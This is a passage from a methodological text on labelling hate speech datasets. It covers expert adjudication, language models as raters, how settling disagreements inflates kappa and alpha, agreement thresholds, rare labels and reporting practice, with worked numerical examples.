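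A better design would have a second panel from the original pool relabel the same posts under the original rules. The labels this panel changed would show the effect of repetition alone, and any further changes by the new raters could be attributed to who they are. Kulkarni and colleagues ran a similar check when they changed raters during their project. Two researchers and a lexicographer refined the guidelines until their agreement reached an α of 0.80, and a labelling company's raters then took over. The original three labelled 100 random tweets from every batch to compare with the company's labels. By the end, agreement had fallen to 0.71.

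### Language models as raters

A project can now have a language model label its contested posts, or all of them. The main attraction is the low cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), labels for comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties cost about 8 cents each from crowd workers and a tenth of a cent each from GPT-5.2. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments as anti-immigrant or not, and two models labelled about 26,000 comments on immigration.

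Both people and models answered two questions. The first was whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and the second was whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The team also tried GPT-5.2 with a single broad question and Qwen3.5, an open model, without its step-by-step reasoning:

| Model and instructions | Comments labelled anti-immigrant |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 21.8% |
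| GPT-5.2, one question | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, no reasoning | 32.0% |

Changing the question therefore made as much difference as changing the model. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats the choice of prompt as a separate source of uncertainty.

The crowd's majority labels marked 21.7 per cent of comments as anti-immigrant, matching GPT-5.2's share, but the crowd labelled a sample in which the team had raised the share of likely anti-immigrant comments from 30 to 40 per cent. On all 26,000 comments, the crowd would probably have labelled between 17 and 20 per cent anti-immigrant, so GPT-5.2 was somewhat stricter than the crowd and Qwen3.5 much stricter. Individual raters varied even more, labelling between 16 and 37 per cent of comments anti-immigrant in the main round.

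An expert who had not seen any labels reviewed 120 of the comments. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88 per cent and with Qwen3.5 on 76 per cent. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. These comments often criticised immigration policy without attacking immigrants, or didn't clearly refer to immigrants.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had gpt-5-mini relabel 7,838 human-labelled texts. Its labels differed from the human ones on 13.6 per cent of the texts, with 748 changing from "not hate" to "hate" and 270 changing the other way. *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025) found that language models labelled more Korean political comments as offensive than classifiers trained on older datasets did. The results could not show whether the models were too strict or the older datasets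 were out of date.

These are tendencies of particular models with particular prompts, and a newer model may behave differently. Before using a model as a rater, a project should have it label a sample that people have also labelled, and compare the two sets of labels by topic as well as overall.

### Confidence on divisive posts

A person can report that a post is difficult to label, but a single label from a model does not show any doubt. Some evidence suggests that this false certainty carries over to classifiers trained on the labels. Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on people's labels had a confidence above 0.90 in 2 to 14 per cent of their mistakes, compared with 11 to 30 per cent for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 per cent for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends only low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would catch fewer of the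 mistakes made by classifiers trained on model labels.

The classifiers with human labels learned from 3,800 comments and the others from about 25,000, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the label source from the effect of the amount of training data. A classifier often becomes more confident with more of it.

Chance and colleagues tested confidence more directly with Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity detector. They compared its score for each post containing a slur with the share of community members who would report the post. The average gap was 0.30 when raters supposed that the author belonged to the targeted group and 0.22 when they supposed otherwise. For the slur against Black people, the gaps were 0.42 and 0.14, and the detector never scored a post containing it below 0.40. Its scores for these posts were much too high if a Black person had written them.

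Even a perfect detector would have had a gap above zero, since only six to nine people rated each post. If a community is evenly divided, the share in a sample of six differs from one half by 0.16 on average. The gap of 0.14 is therefore about as small as could be expected on such posts, but 0.42 is far too large to be sampling error.

Neither study tested the confidence a language model reports in its labels. A project could have a model give a percentage confidence with each label and compare it with the share of a large panel that chose the same label. If the model gives 95 per cent on posts that divide the panel evenly, its confidence is a poor guide to which posts need human attention.

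### Why one model's votes are not independent

Asking one model the same question five times is not equivalent to asking five raters. The model should normally give the same answer each time if the randomness in its output is turned off. Turning randomness on makes the answers vary, but they all come from a model with the same training and the same blind spots.

Suppose a model labels 98 per cent of posts correctly, except on one topic it misreads, where it labels only 5 per cent correctly. If that topic makes up 15 per cent of posts, the model is right 84 per cent of the time overall.

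| | One vote | Majority of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| The same model five times | 84% | 85% |
| Five independent raters | 84% | 97% |

Asking the model the same question repeatedly removes its occasional slips but leaves almost all of its errors on the topic it misreads. Any two of its votes would agree on about 95 per cent of posts, so a project that measured only agreement would conclude that its labels were excellent.

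Using different models as raters helps less than it seems to. In the TikTok study, all four combinations of model and instructions labelled comments about border control as anti-immigrant more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. A second model would therefore have repeated the first one's mistakes, though there were too few such comments to affect the overall scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models used as raters tend to agree with one another more than people do, and that a project that relies on them can lose the disagreement that makes human votes informative.

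The same problem arises when a model breaks ties between people. In the running example, ordinary raters casting the third vote would call about half of the 100 contested posts hateful, for a total of about 170. A model that leans towards "hate" on posts that divide people might call 80 of the 100 hateful, for a total of 200. Running the model again would give nearly the same 200 posts, so the labels would be reliable but still biased.

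## Expert adjudication and discussion

When raters disagree about a post, projects can have an adjudicator choose the label instead of adding a third rater's vote. The adjudicator is usually an expert or one of the researchers who wrote the guidelines. Projects can also have the original raters explain their labels to one another until they agree. Both methods give the hardest posts more time than they got in the first round and make it possible to apply the rules to them consistently. The drawback is that one person or a small group decides every disputed label.

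### What the adjudicator sees and may change

Showing the adjudicator the raters' labels can prevent oversights, since a rater may have recognised a coded phrase that the adjudicator would have missed. But the labels can also sway the adjudicator, and one who simply follows the majority of three raters adds nothing. A project can get the benefits of both showing and hiding the labels by having the adjudicator record a decision first, then look at the raters' labels and change the decision if necessary. If the project keeps both decisions, it can measure how often the raters' labels changed the adjudicator's mind.

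Some projects let the adjudicator choose a label that no rater picked. Otherwise, an adjudicator who thinks both raters are wrong still has to choose one of their labels. Projects can also require a written reason for each decision. This takes time, but it lets other people check the decision and helps the project identify posts that depend on the same rule.

Finally, the adjudicator may be allowed to rewrite the guidelines. Contested posts are the best guide to where the rules are unclear, yet among the 24 datasets whose makers held meetings, Wang and colleagues found reports of refining the guidelines afterwards for only 10. When a rule changes, someone has to recheck the earlier labels, including those the raters agreed on. If the adjudicator wrote the guidelines and does not update them, some decisions will follow unwritten intentions, and another team could not reproduce them.

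### One expert for each contested tweet

*Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020) gives enough detail to show what its adjudicators changed. The team collected 20,000 tweets from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic and replaced the hashtags with neutral placeholders so that hostile hashtags would not sway the raters. Two of 26 trained raters independently put each tweet into one of five categories. If they disagreed, one of two experts, both doctoral students who had written the guidelines, read the tweet and both labels and made the final decision. The expert could choose a category that neither rater had picked.

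| Category | Average κ between raters | Share of final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.64 | 67.6% |
| Hostility | 0.53 | 19.5% |
| Discussion of prejudice | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Counter speech | 0.33 | 0.6% |
| Criticism | 0.27 | 7.2% |

The raters found it hardest to separate criticism from hostility. The guidelines classed saying that the Chinese government hid information as criticism, but saying that hiding information was typical of the government as hostility. Merging counter speech with discussion of prejudice gave a κ of 0.5, slightly higher than the 0.46 for discussion of prejudice alone. That is the fairer comparison because counter speech makes up only a tenth of the merged category.

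The raters disagreed on 4,478 tweets (22 per cent). On balance, the experts moved these tweets out of the neutral category. Of the raters' votes on them, 34 per cent were for neutral and 31.6 per cent for hostility, compared with 29 and 35 per cent of the experts' decisions. The counts that the team gives for its additional labels also reveal where the 3,898 hostility labels came from:

| Origin of the hostility label | Tweets | Share |
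|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose it | 2,339 | 60% |
| One rater chose it and the expert agreed | 1,454 | 37% |
| Neither rater chose it, but the expert did | 105 | 3% |

Two experts therefore decided 40 per cent of the labels that matter most in this dataset. They did not systematically favour the more severe label. About 2,830 of the contested tweets had one vote for hostility, and the experts upheld roughly half of those votes. Their decisions left 19.5 per cent of the dataset labelled hostile. Always keeping the more severe label would have made it 26 per cent, and picking at random between the two raters' labels would have made it about 19 per cent. Because the experts' total is so close to the random one, they improved on random picking only if they were better at choosing which tweets to label hostile, and the totals don't measure that.

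In 347 cases (7.7 per cent of the contested tweets), the expert chose a category that neither rater had picked. Most often, one rater had chosen hostility, the other had chosen neutral, and the expert decided on criticism. About 140 of the 1,433 tweets labelled as criticism got that label though neither rater had chosen it. Vidgen and colleagues see these cases as evidence that hate speech projects need experts, because even trained raters can both be wrong. But criticism lies between hostility and neutral, and the experts could see both votes, so some of these decisions may be compromises. If the experts had decided before seeing the votes, it would have been possible to tell the two explanations apart.

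The experts decided only the main category. Only raters who labelled a tweet hostile had marked whether it contained a threat, dehumanized people or attacked an individual. The 105 tweets that only an expert considered hostile therefore have none of these finer labels, and another 1,454 have them from only one rater. Even where two raters answered, both saw a threat in 99 tweets and only one did in 251. An adjudicator who changes a main label should also fill in the finer labels that depend on it.

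### Panels and meetings

In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) used a panel of four experts for a dataset of 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab. Two were researchers on the project and two were among its most experienced raters. Three women labelled each comment as sexist or not, and then by type. If they disagreed about whether a comment was sexist, an expert decided. An expert decided the type only if all three raters chose different ones. A project that promotes raters in this way should not let them adjudicate posts they have already labelled.

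When a project requires unanimity, adding raters sends more posts to the experts, or removes more posts if the project discards contested ones. If 80 per cent of the pool would call a comment sexist, five raters would disagree about it two thirds of the time. An expert would then decide the label and could overrule four of the five raters.

The team of experts trained its 19 raters and selected them partly for agreeing with its own labels, using a test on 200 comments that each rater had to pass. The raters' majority vote on those comments matched the team's answers 96 per cent of the time on whether a comment was sexist. But on the 57 sexist comments, it matched only 84 per cent of the time on the four broad types and 72 per cent on the eleven finer ones.

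*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Contextual Abuse Dataset, which contains 26,550 titles, posts and comments from Reddit. Two raters read each conversation in order and labelled every entry independently. They then discussed every disagreement in a meeting led by an expert, who referred to the guidelines. The team revised these guidelines as it went along. At the end, the expert reviewed all the entries in one go to make the labels consistent.

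That final review addressed the problem of labels made under older rules. It also gave the expert the last word on every entry, even when the raters had agreed from the start. The team says some labels look wrong until several people have reviewed the entry, such as when an apparent insult to a politician turns out to mock the politician's opponents.

Fleiss' κ was 0.583 overall, 0.754 for slurs used without hate and only 0.267 for counter speech. These figures must describe the labels raters gave before the meetings, since the meetings resolved every disagreement. A rater's labels within a conversation may also depend on one another, because a rater who misses an abusive remark also misses the replies that are abusive only because they support it.

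*Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) describes a different project, in which raters with varied ethnicities, genders and native languages met weekly and settled disagreements as a group, with no single authority. They looked up unfamiliar terms in sources such as Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang definitions, and relied on one another's cultural knowledge. A mixed group is more likely than a lone adjudicator to already know a given dialect or in-joke. The meetings also let the team check on the raters' emotional health.

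The six raters of *Counter with Evidence!* used their pilot discussions mainly to write rules for labelling the other posts, including an order of priority for posts that fit several types, with dehumanizing language first. In the main phase, the reported agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.915, labelled as Cohen's κ.

The 0.915 figure appears to be raw agreement rather than κ. All fifteen values behind it are exact multiples of 0.002, which is expected for raw agreement on 500 posts but very unlikely for κ. With the dataset's mix of types, it corresponds to a κ of about 0.89, which is still very high. It is better evidence than the pilot figure because the raters had not discussed these posts. But the six raters shared a research background and any habits they had formed in the pilot. Having a newcomer label the posts after reading only the guidelines would show how much of the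 agreement comes from the rules.

| Project | Raters per post | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues, tweets on East Asia | 2 | One of two experts |
| Kirk and colleagues, sexism | 3 | An expert from a panel of four |
| Vidgen and colleagues, Reddit abuse | 2 | The raters, led by an expert who later reviews everything |
| *Counter with Evidence!*, pilot posts | 6 | The raters |

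### Experiments on discussion

Projects whose raters meet to discuss disagreements settle nearly all of them. The raters of the Turkish dataset SarcasTraps, for example, still disagreed on only five posts after discussion. But if raters must agree on a label before a meeting ends, a high settlement rate does not show that anyone was persuaded.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, ran an experiment in which groups were free not to agree. They recruited 316 crowd workers for two tasks: deciding whether product reviews were sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. Neither task involves hate speech, but sarcasm is similar in that people lack a shared definition. The experiment had these steps:

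1. Workers labelled ten texts on their own.
2. The system formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two.
3. The groups discussed each contested text in an online chat, under invented names. Each member had to explain their label at least once.
4. After a second round of discussion, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case as "irresolvable".

The team counted a case as settled only if everyone still in the group ended with the same label. It analysed 308 groups, including 102 that had lost a member and were split one against one. Groups were less likely to settle a case when workers blamed their disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence in the text or personal taste. In the team's statistical model, the odds of settling a case were about 77 per cent lower if everyone in the group blamed a vague definition than if nobody did. Groups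 split two to one also had about half the odds of settling a case that groups split one to one had.

Groups were more likely to agree when one member did most of the writing. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing when its quietest member writes a fifth as much as its most talkative one. The model predicts that the chance would fall to about 23 per cent if the two wrote equal amounts. The result fits two explanations. Talkative people may wear the others down, or workers who notice an obvious misreading may concede in a few words, so that easy cases produce lopsided conversations.

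The experiment cannot show whether a senior person prevails, because the workers were anonymous strangers. The team chose text chat partly because earlier research suggested that it reduces the influence of tone of voice. Raters in a hate speech project usually know who leads the meeting and who wrote the rules, so the pressure to give way is probably stronger. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite research on juries, which found that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the result. Raters' confidence after a meeting is therefore poor evidence that they reached the right label.

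The workers could earn a bonus of 50 cents per case if everyone in the group chose the correct answer, which rewarded agreement. But the team gave workers with few contested texts extra texts to label, so that nobody could save time by guessing what the others would say. In a hate speech project where each disagreement lengthens a meeting, raters have a reason to choose the label they expect from their colleague. Paying for meetings by the hour reduces that incentive.

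Discussion can also improve the rules. After talking, 43 per cent of workers on the sarcasm task blamed a vague definition for their disagreement, a cause that had not stood out among those they expected beforehand. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested the effect of such rules on toxicity ratings of online comments. Its method uses a first round of ratings to measure how unsure individual raters are about a comment and how much they differ from one another. Comments that leave raters unsure get more context, and those that divide them go to a discussion that produces new guidelines.

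The new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2 per cent on the tenth of comments where it was highest. Added context reduced uncertainty by 25.7 per cent on the tenth that left individual raters most unsure. The 11.2 per cent reduction is modest, and part of it may be chance, because items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time. Giving context for every comment, including the clear ones, raised disagreement by 3.5 per cent. Chen and Zhang also cite earlier work in which discussion failed because the raters lacked context. A project should therefore find out what a post replies to before asking raters to discuss it.

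### Repeating the adjudicator's work

Labels can still be wrong after adjudication. The East Asian prejudice team examined 340 tweets where its classifier disagreed with the published label and concluded that the label was wrong for 58 (17 per cent). In the sexism dataset, the ten best competing systems all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments. Two of the researchers, probably the two who had served on the expert panel, checked 100 of these and found 24 wrong labels. They considered 9 of the 24 to be grey areas, where a little more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines would change the label.

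Both checks covered only items where classifiers disagreed with the labels, so they overstate the error rate for the whole dataset and miss any mistakes the classifiers share. People who check labels they helped to make will rarely notice a problem with their own threshold for hate speech.

In the running example, two raters disagree on 100 of 1,000 posts and agree that 120 are hateful. Suppose adjudicator X would call 70 of the contested posts hateful and adjudicator Y would call only 30 of those 70 hateful. The dataset then contains 190 hateful posts if the project hires X and 150 if it hires Y. A single adjudicator's strictness or leniency affects every contested post. If a different person cast the third vote on each post, strict and lenient raters would largely cancel out. A panel of three that votes on each post would also limit the effect, unless all three come from the same research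 team and are similarly strict or lenient.

The project cannot tell whether it has hired X or Y unless a second adjudicator repeats part of the work. The comparison should cover only contested posts:

| Posts compared | Agreement between X and Y | κ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 96% | 0.86 |
| The 100 contested posts | 60% | 0.31 |

The first row looks excellent because it includes 900 posts that neither adjudicator decided.

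A project with thousands of contested posts could have a second adjudicator decide 200 of them without seeing the first one's decisions. If the two agreed on 70 per cent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. A project that already employs two adjudicators can also assign contested posts to them at random and compare how often each chooses "hate". If the two experts on the East Asian prejudice project had each received a random half of the contested tweets, a gap of more than about three points between their shares of hostility labels would probably have reflected a real difference between them. This comparison requires no extra adjudication, but it would not reveal a disagreement about which posts are hateful if both adjudicators chose "hate" equally often.

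Under prescriptive guidelines, low agreement between adjudicators means that the written rules do not determine how to label the disputed posts. The project should then have the adjudicators compare their reasons, rewrite the rule and label the affected posts again. If they still disagree, the final label depends on which adjudicator the project asked, and the project should document this.

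## Measuring agreement again after disagreements are settled

After settling contested posts, a project may recalculate κ or α, and the figure nearly always goes up. The rise seldom means that the labels have become more reliable, because agreement measures reliability only when it compares votes that raters cast independently. By this stage, either the project has removed the disagreements or it is comparing the votes with labels derived from those same votes.

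### How settling raises the figure

In the running example, raters A and B agree on 900 of 1,000 posts, and κ is 0.65. If the project discards the 100 contested posts, A and B agree on everything that remains:

Aₑ = (120/900)² + (780/900)² ≈ 0.769

κ = (1 − 0.769) / (1 − 0.769) = 1

If the posts that raters disagreed on are discarded, κ for the remaining posts is 1, even if the raters agreed on only 50 posts out of 1,000, as long as they labeled some of those hateful and some not. This κ therefore gives no information about the raters, and some of the remaining agreements are still due to chance.

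Now suppose that a third rater settles the 100 posts instead, calling 60 hateful and 40 not hateful. If the 60 include 30 posts that A had called hateful and 30 that B had, rater A compares with the final labels as follows:

| | Final: hate | Final: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hate** | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| **A: not hate** | 30 | 800 | 830 |
| **Total** | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Aₑ = (0.17 × 0.18) + (0.83 × 0.82) ≈ 0.711

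κ = (0.95 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.83

Rater B also scores 0.83, though neither of them has changed a vote. On each contested post, the final label must match either A or B, so on average each of them gains half of the contested posts whatever the third rater decides. Tossing a coin for each post would give 0.82. When the final labels contain as much hate as the raters' own votes, the rule is:

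κ with the final labels = (1 + κ between the raters) / 2

Two raters who agreed no more than chance predicts would therefore score 0.5 against the final labels if a coin toss settled their disagreements. Krippendorff's guide for users of a text analysis program, *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, reserves the word "accuracy" for agreement with a trusted standard. A and B supplied most of the standard used to calculate the 0.83, so it doesn't measure accuracy in this sense.

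The project could also add the 100 new votes to the data and recalculate α. There are now 2,100 votes, 400 of them for "hate". The contested posts hold 300 of the votes, and two thirds of the pairs of votes on each of these posts differ:

Dₒ = (300/2,100) × (2/3) ≈ 0.095

Dₑ = 2 × 400 × 1,700 / (2,100 × 2,099) ≈ 0.309

α = 1 − 0.095/0.309 ≈ 0.69

α was 0.65 before. It rises because the third rater saw only the posts that had already divided the others. Suppose this rater had labelled all 1,000 posts and agreed with A 90 per cent of the time and with B 90 per cent of the time. That would mean 100 disagreements with each of them. Only 50 of the 100 with A can fall on the contested posts, so the third rater would have contradicted both A and B on 50 of the 900 posts they agreed on. Including those votes would bring Dₒ back to 0.10 and α back to about 0.65.

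Meetings have the same effect as discarding, since raters who must reach a consensus end up with identical labels. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training and choosing raters who know one another well also inflate agreement. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, separates agreement measured before disagreements were settled from agreement measured after. Two people coded each paper, and a third decided when they differed. The reported κ of 0.87 on the main question comes from the votes before the third person stepped in. Fifteen other fields had a κ of 1.00, but according to the survey, the coders had entered a consensus text there, so the figure doesn't estimate reliability.

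A project can also discard disagreements before it measures agreement. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante correctly measured κ on their Mexican video clips before applying the severity rule, but they had already dropped 162 of 1,540 clips because one or both raters considered them irrelevant. The κ of 0.42 for the three labels therefore leaves out any disagreements about whether a clip was relevant.

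### New raters and a fresh sample

Recalculating agreement is informative when it involves new independent votes, usually after a change to the guidelines. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, say that raters must work separately from the same instructions, that the items should be a random sample of the data in question, and that the raters should be of a kind that another team could find. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a team testing and revising its guidelines until agreement is good enough to start the full labelling.

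The raters should be new because the first raters remember how the team settled particular cases, including decisions missing from the written guidelines. The posts should be new for the same reason. They should also be a random sample, because contested posts are harder than average and agreement on them alone cannot be compared with the original 0.65.

Votes cast before and after disagreements are settled should not be combined in one agreement calculation. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, raters who used explicit criteria agreed with each other far more than raters without criteria did. Agreement was lowest when only one rater in a pair had used the criteria.

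The sample has to be large enough to detect an improvement. Suppose two new raters label 300 new posts under revised guidelines and agree on 93 per cent, with hate as common as before. κ rises from 0.65 to 0.75, but the margin of error on that increase is about 0.12, so the guidelines may not have helped. With 1,000 new posts, the margin would be about 0.09, and the improvement would be larger than chance would normally produce.

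### Two teams and two sets of final labels

Measuring agreement on a fresh sample tests the guidelines and the raters, but the final labels also depend on how the project settles disagreements. Wong and Paritosh's k-rater reliability tests the whole procedure by having two separate teams label the same posts, settle disagreements within each team, and compare their final labels. The teams can use any suitable agreement coefficient, since the calculation treats each team's final labels as one rater's labels.

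The results can differ a lot from the figures a project gets by comparing its own votes with its own final labels. Tossing a coin between two conflicting votes amounts to picking one rater's vote at random, so two teams that settled posts this way would agree with each other only as well as two single raters do, at a κ of about 0.65 in the running example. The same procedure scored 0.82 when measured against the original raters.

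The hypothetical set of 1,000 posts from the discussion of extra votes, which mixes clear posts with divisive ones, shows how the procedures compare. In the last row, "discarded" counts as a third label:

| Procedure both teams follow | Posts with different outcomes | κ between teams |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per post | 97 | 0.61 |
| Two raters, and a third if they differ | 53 | 0.77 |
| Two raters, discarding contested posts | 153 | 0.54 |

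Each team that discards contested posts would report perfect agreement on the posts it kept. Yet each would drop about 97 posts, and only about 28 of them would be the same. Most of the 153 differences are posts that one team kept and the other dropped. The teams would label only about 14 of the posts they both kept differently.

The two teams also need separate adjudicators. If the same person settles the contested posts of both teams, that person's strictness affects both sets of labels, and comparing the sets won't reveal it.

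Wong and Paritosh expect some readers to be uneasy about a reliability figure that a project can raise by collecting more votes, without improving its guidelines. This is one reason they want projects to also report agreement between individual raters.

### The two figures for GOTHate

GOTHate, the dataset of 51,367 English and Hindi tweets by Kulkarni and colleagues, has two published values of α that measure different things:

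| | α = 0.80 | α = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two researchers and a lexicographer | Ten professional raters, checked against the first three |
| Tweets | A random sample of 1,000 | 100 random tweets from every batch of 2,500 |
| Guidelines | Revised until α reached 0.80 | Already written |

Agreement scores vary between rounds because of sampling error, so a team that stops revising as soon as it reaches its target, as this one did at 0.80, will tend to stop on a round that scored high by chance. The three raters had also written the rules together. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-standing collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research, regardless of the instructions.

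The 0.71 is better evidence about the guidelines, because it shows how well people outside the research team could follow them. It is an average over about 20 batches, or roughly 2,000 tweets. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of labelling such varied tweets, but the new raters and the stopping rule could also explain it. They do not say whether they compared the two groups' individual raters or their majority labels, and majority labels would normally agree better. Either way, 0.71 does not show how well a second team's final labels would match the published ones.

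They also report that 60 per cent of the disagreements were in the "provocative" class, which makes up 21 per cent of the tweets. If this means that one of the raters had chosen "provocative", the figure is close to what chance would produce. Every disagreement involves two of the four labels, so if raters picked labels at random, in the proportions of the final dataset, about 54 per cent of their disagreements would involve "provocative".

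### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Projects may be tempted to report recalculated agreement because it can cross the customary thresholds. In the running example, the raw κ of 0.65 is just below 0.67, the minimum for tentative conclusions. Adding the third votes raises α to 0.69, and comparing raters with the final labels gives 0.83, above the 0.80 threshold for good agreement.

Artstein and Poesio trace the 0.67 and 0.80 thresholds to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. They describe the 0.67 boundary as "highly tentative and cautious". An influential 1996 article recommended both thresholds to language researchers, who then treated them as a standard. By 2004 Krippendorff considered 0.80 the absolute minimum for serious purposes and called even that "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often accept anything above 0.4.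 Artstein and Poesio reviewed a decade of language research and found that practical experience had not settled which level is adequate.

Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, accept an agreement coefficient of 0.70 in some exploratory studies and 0.80 in most others. For their own data, they required either an α of at least 0.70 or raw agreement of at least 90 per cent. The running example would meet this requirement through its raw agreement, although its α is too low.

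Published agreement figures for hate speech vary more widely than any of these conventions allow for. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one project with a κ of 0.98 and another with 0.19, and notes that many report no figure. Simple yes-or-no schemes usually produce higher agreement than complex ones, so a fixed threshold favours projects with simpler labelling tasks. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the same thresholds should apply to agreement between two teams' final labels, and nobody has settled the question.

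### Rare labels

A threshold also treats projects differently according to how much hate their data contain. Suppose that every rater catches 80 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.22 |

The raters are equally skilled in all three rows. A project that samples tweets at random will therefore report a much lower κ than one that searches for slurs, even if both hire the same people. The low κ is still a good reason to be cautious about the hate labels, because in the last row only 29 per cent of the posts that one rater flags are hateful, and a second rater would flag only 24 per cent of the posts the first one flagged.

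Some researchers use a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, to avoid low scores on unbalanced data. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* reports it beside κ, and both rose when raters used explicit criteria. James describes AC1 as more stable when one label dominates. With two labels, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of posts that raters call hateful. For the running example this gives:

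Aₑ = 2 × 0.17 × 0.83 ≈ 0.282

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.282) / (1 − 0.282) ≈ 0.86

The same votes score 0.65 on one coefficient and 0.86 on the other. Two raters who each flagged 17 per cent of posts at random would agree 71.8 per cent of the time and score 0.61 on AC1 but 0 on κ. A project that reports AC1 should also report κ, and should not judge AC1 by the thresholds Krippendorff proposed for α.

Rare labels also need larger samples. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's advice that the sample should contain enough posts with a label to produce at least five agreements on it by chance. If a label applies to a share p of posts, that requires 5/p² posts. If 17 per cent of posts are hate, 173 posts are enough, but at 5 per cent the sample needs 2,000 and at 1 per cent it needs 50,000. By this rule, 300 posts are enough only for labels that apply to at least 13 per cent of them, though Lombard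 and colleagues consider larger samples rarely necessary.

### Confidence intervals

Hayes and Krippendorff calculate intervals for α by bootstrapping: drawing new samples from the existing data many times and recalculating α for each. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, though not everyone rated every article. α was 0.76, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The method also estimates the risk that the true value is below a chosen minimum, which was about 1 per cent for a minimum of 0.70 and 95 per cent for 0.80.

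This is more useful than testing whether agreement is better than chance, which nearly any project would pass. Under Cohen's approximation, the true κ in the running example has roughly a three in four chance of being below 0.67 and almost no chance of reaching 0.80.

Such intervals reflect the choice of posts but not the choice of raters. Artstein explains that resampling raters doesn't work, because the same person would turn up twice and agree perfectly with herself. The alternative is to calculate agreement for every pair or group. In one study Artstein cites, five people judged computer-written sentences. Their overall α was 0.71, but α for individual pairs ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and the four lowest pairs all included the same person. For their dataset of tweets about East Asia, Vidgen and colleagues calculated κ for each pair of raters and took the average, minimum and maximum.

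### Agreement for each label and source

A single coefficient can also hide labels or types of post on which raters hardly agree. In the earlier example with three parent labels, κ was 0.76 overall but only 0.48 for separating hate from everything else. A project can calculate κ for each label by merging all the others into one, as long as it publishes every result and not just the highest.

Pooling posts from different sources can create agreement that does not exist within any of them. Suppose that raters A and B label 100 posts from an extremist forum and 100 comments from a news site:

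| | Forum | News site | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "hate" | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Only A says "hate" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Only B says "hate" | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Both say "not hate" | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| κ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Within each source, the raters agree exactly as often as chance predicts. The pooled κ is 0.64 only because they label forum posts hateful more often than news comments, which they could do without reading the text.

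Artstein found the same effect in real data. Four people rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. α was 0.79 for all replies and 0.79 for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up half of the data. Artstein therefore recommends reporting agreement separately for each uniform part of a dataset. In hate speech, these parts could be platforms, languages or targeted groups. Tonneau and colleagues report a κ of 0.50 for all their tweets combined, but the values for individual languages range from 0.36 to 0.65.

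### What a dataset paper should report

Papers often document their rating process incompletely, even when they give an agreement figure. Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998, of which 137 discussed reliability. Of those 137 papers, 74 per cent did not explain whether or how the researchers had resolved disagreements, 59 per cent gave no separate figures for individual variables, and 38 per cent left out the size of the reliability sample. Lombard and colleagues also ask papers to report the number of raters, whether they include the researchers, and the approximate hours of training.

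For a hate speech dataset, a short table can hold the essentials. This one describes the running example after a third rater has settled the contested posts. The repeat sample in the last row is hypothetical:

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement, from independent votes | 90% of 1,000 posts; κ = 0.65 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.71) |
| Contested posts | 100, or 10% |
| Discarded posts | None |
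| Relabelled posts | 100, of which 60 became "hate" and 40 "not hate" |
| Who decided | One more rater from the same pool, who did not see the earlier votes |
| Agreement on a repeat sample | A second team repeated the whole procedure on 300 random posts and matched 93% of the final labels; κ = 0.76 (0.67 to 0.86) |

A project that discarded posts should report how many it discarded for each label that raters had proposed. If it has several labels or sources, it should give the first and last rows for each.

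Readers can also use the counts, along with the published share of posts labeled as hate, to work out how much that share could have changed if the contested posts had been settled differently.

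## Keeping every vote instead of settling on one label

A project can also leave disagreements unresolved and publish the label each rater chose. Anyone who needs a single label can still take the majority, whereas publishing only the majority label would lose the individual votes. Developers can also train a classifier on those votes.

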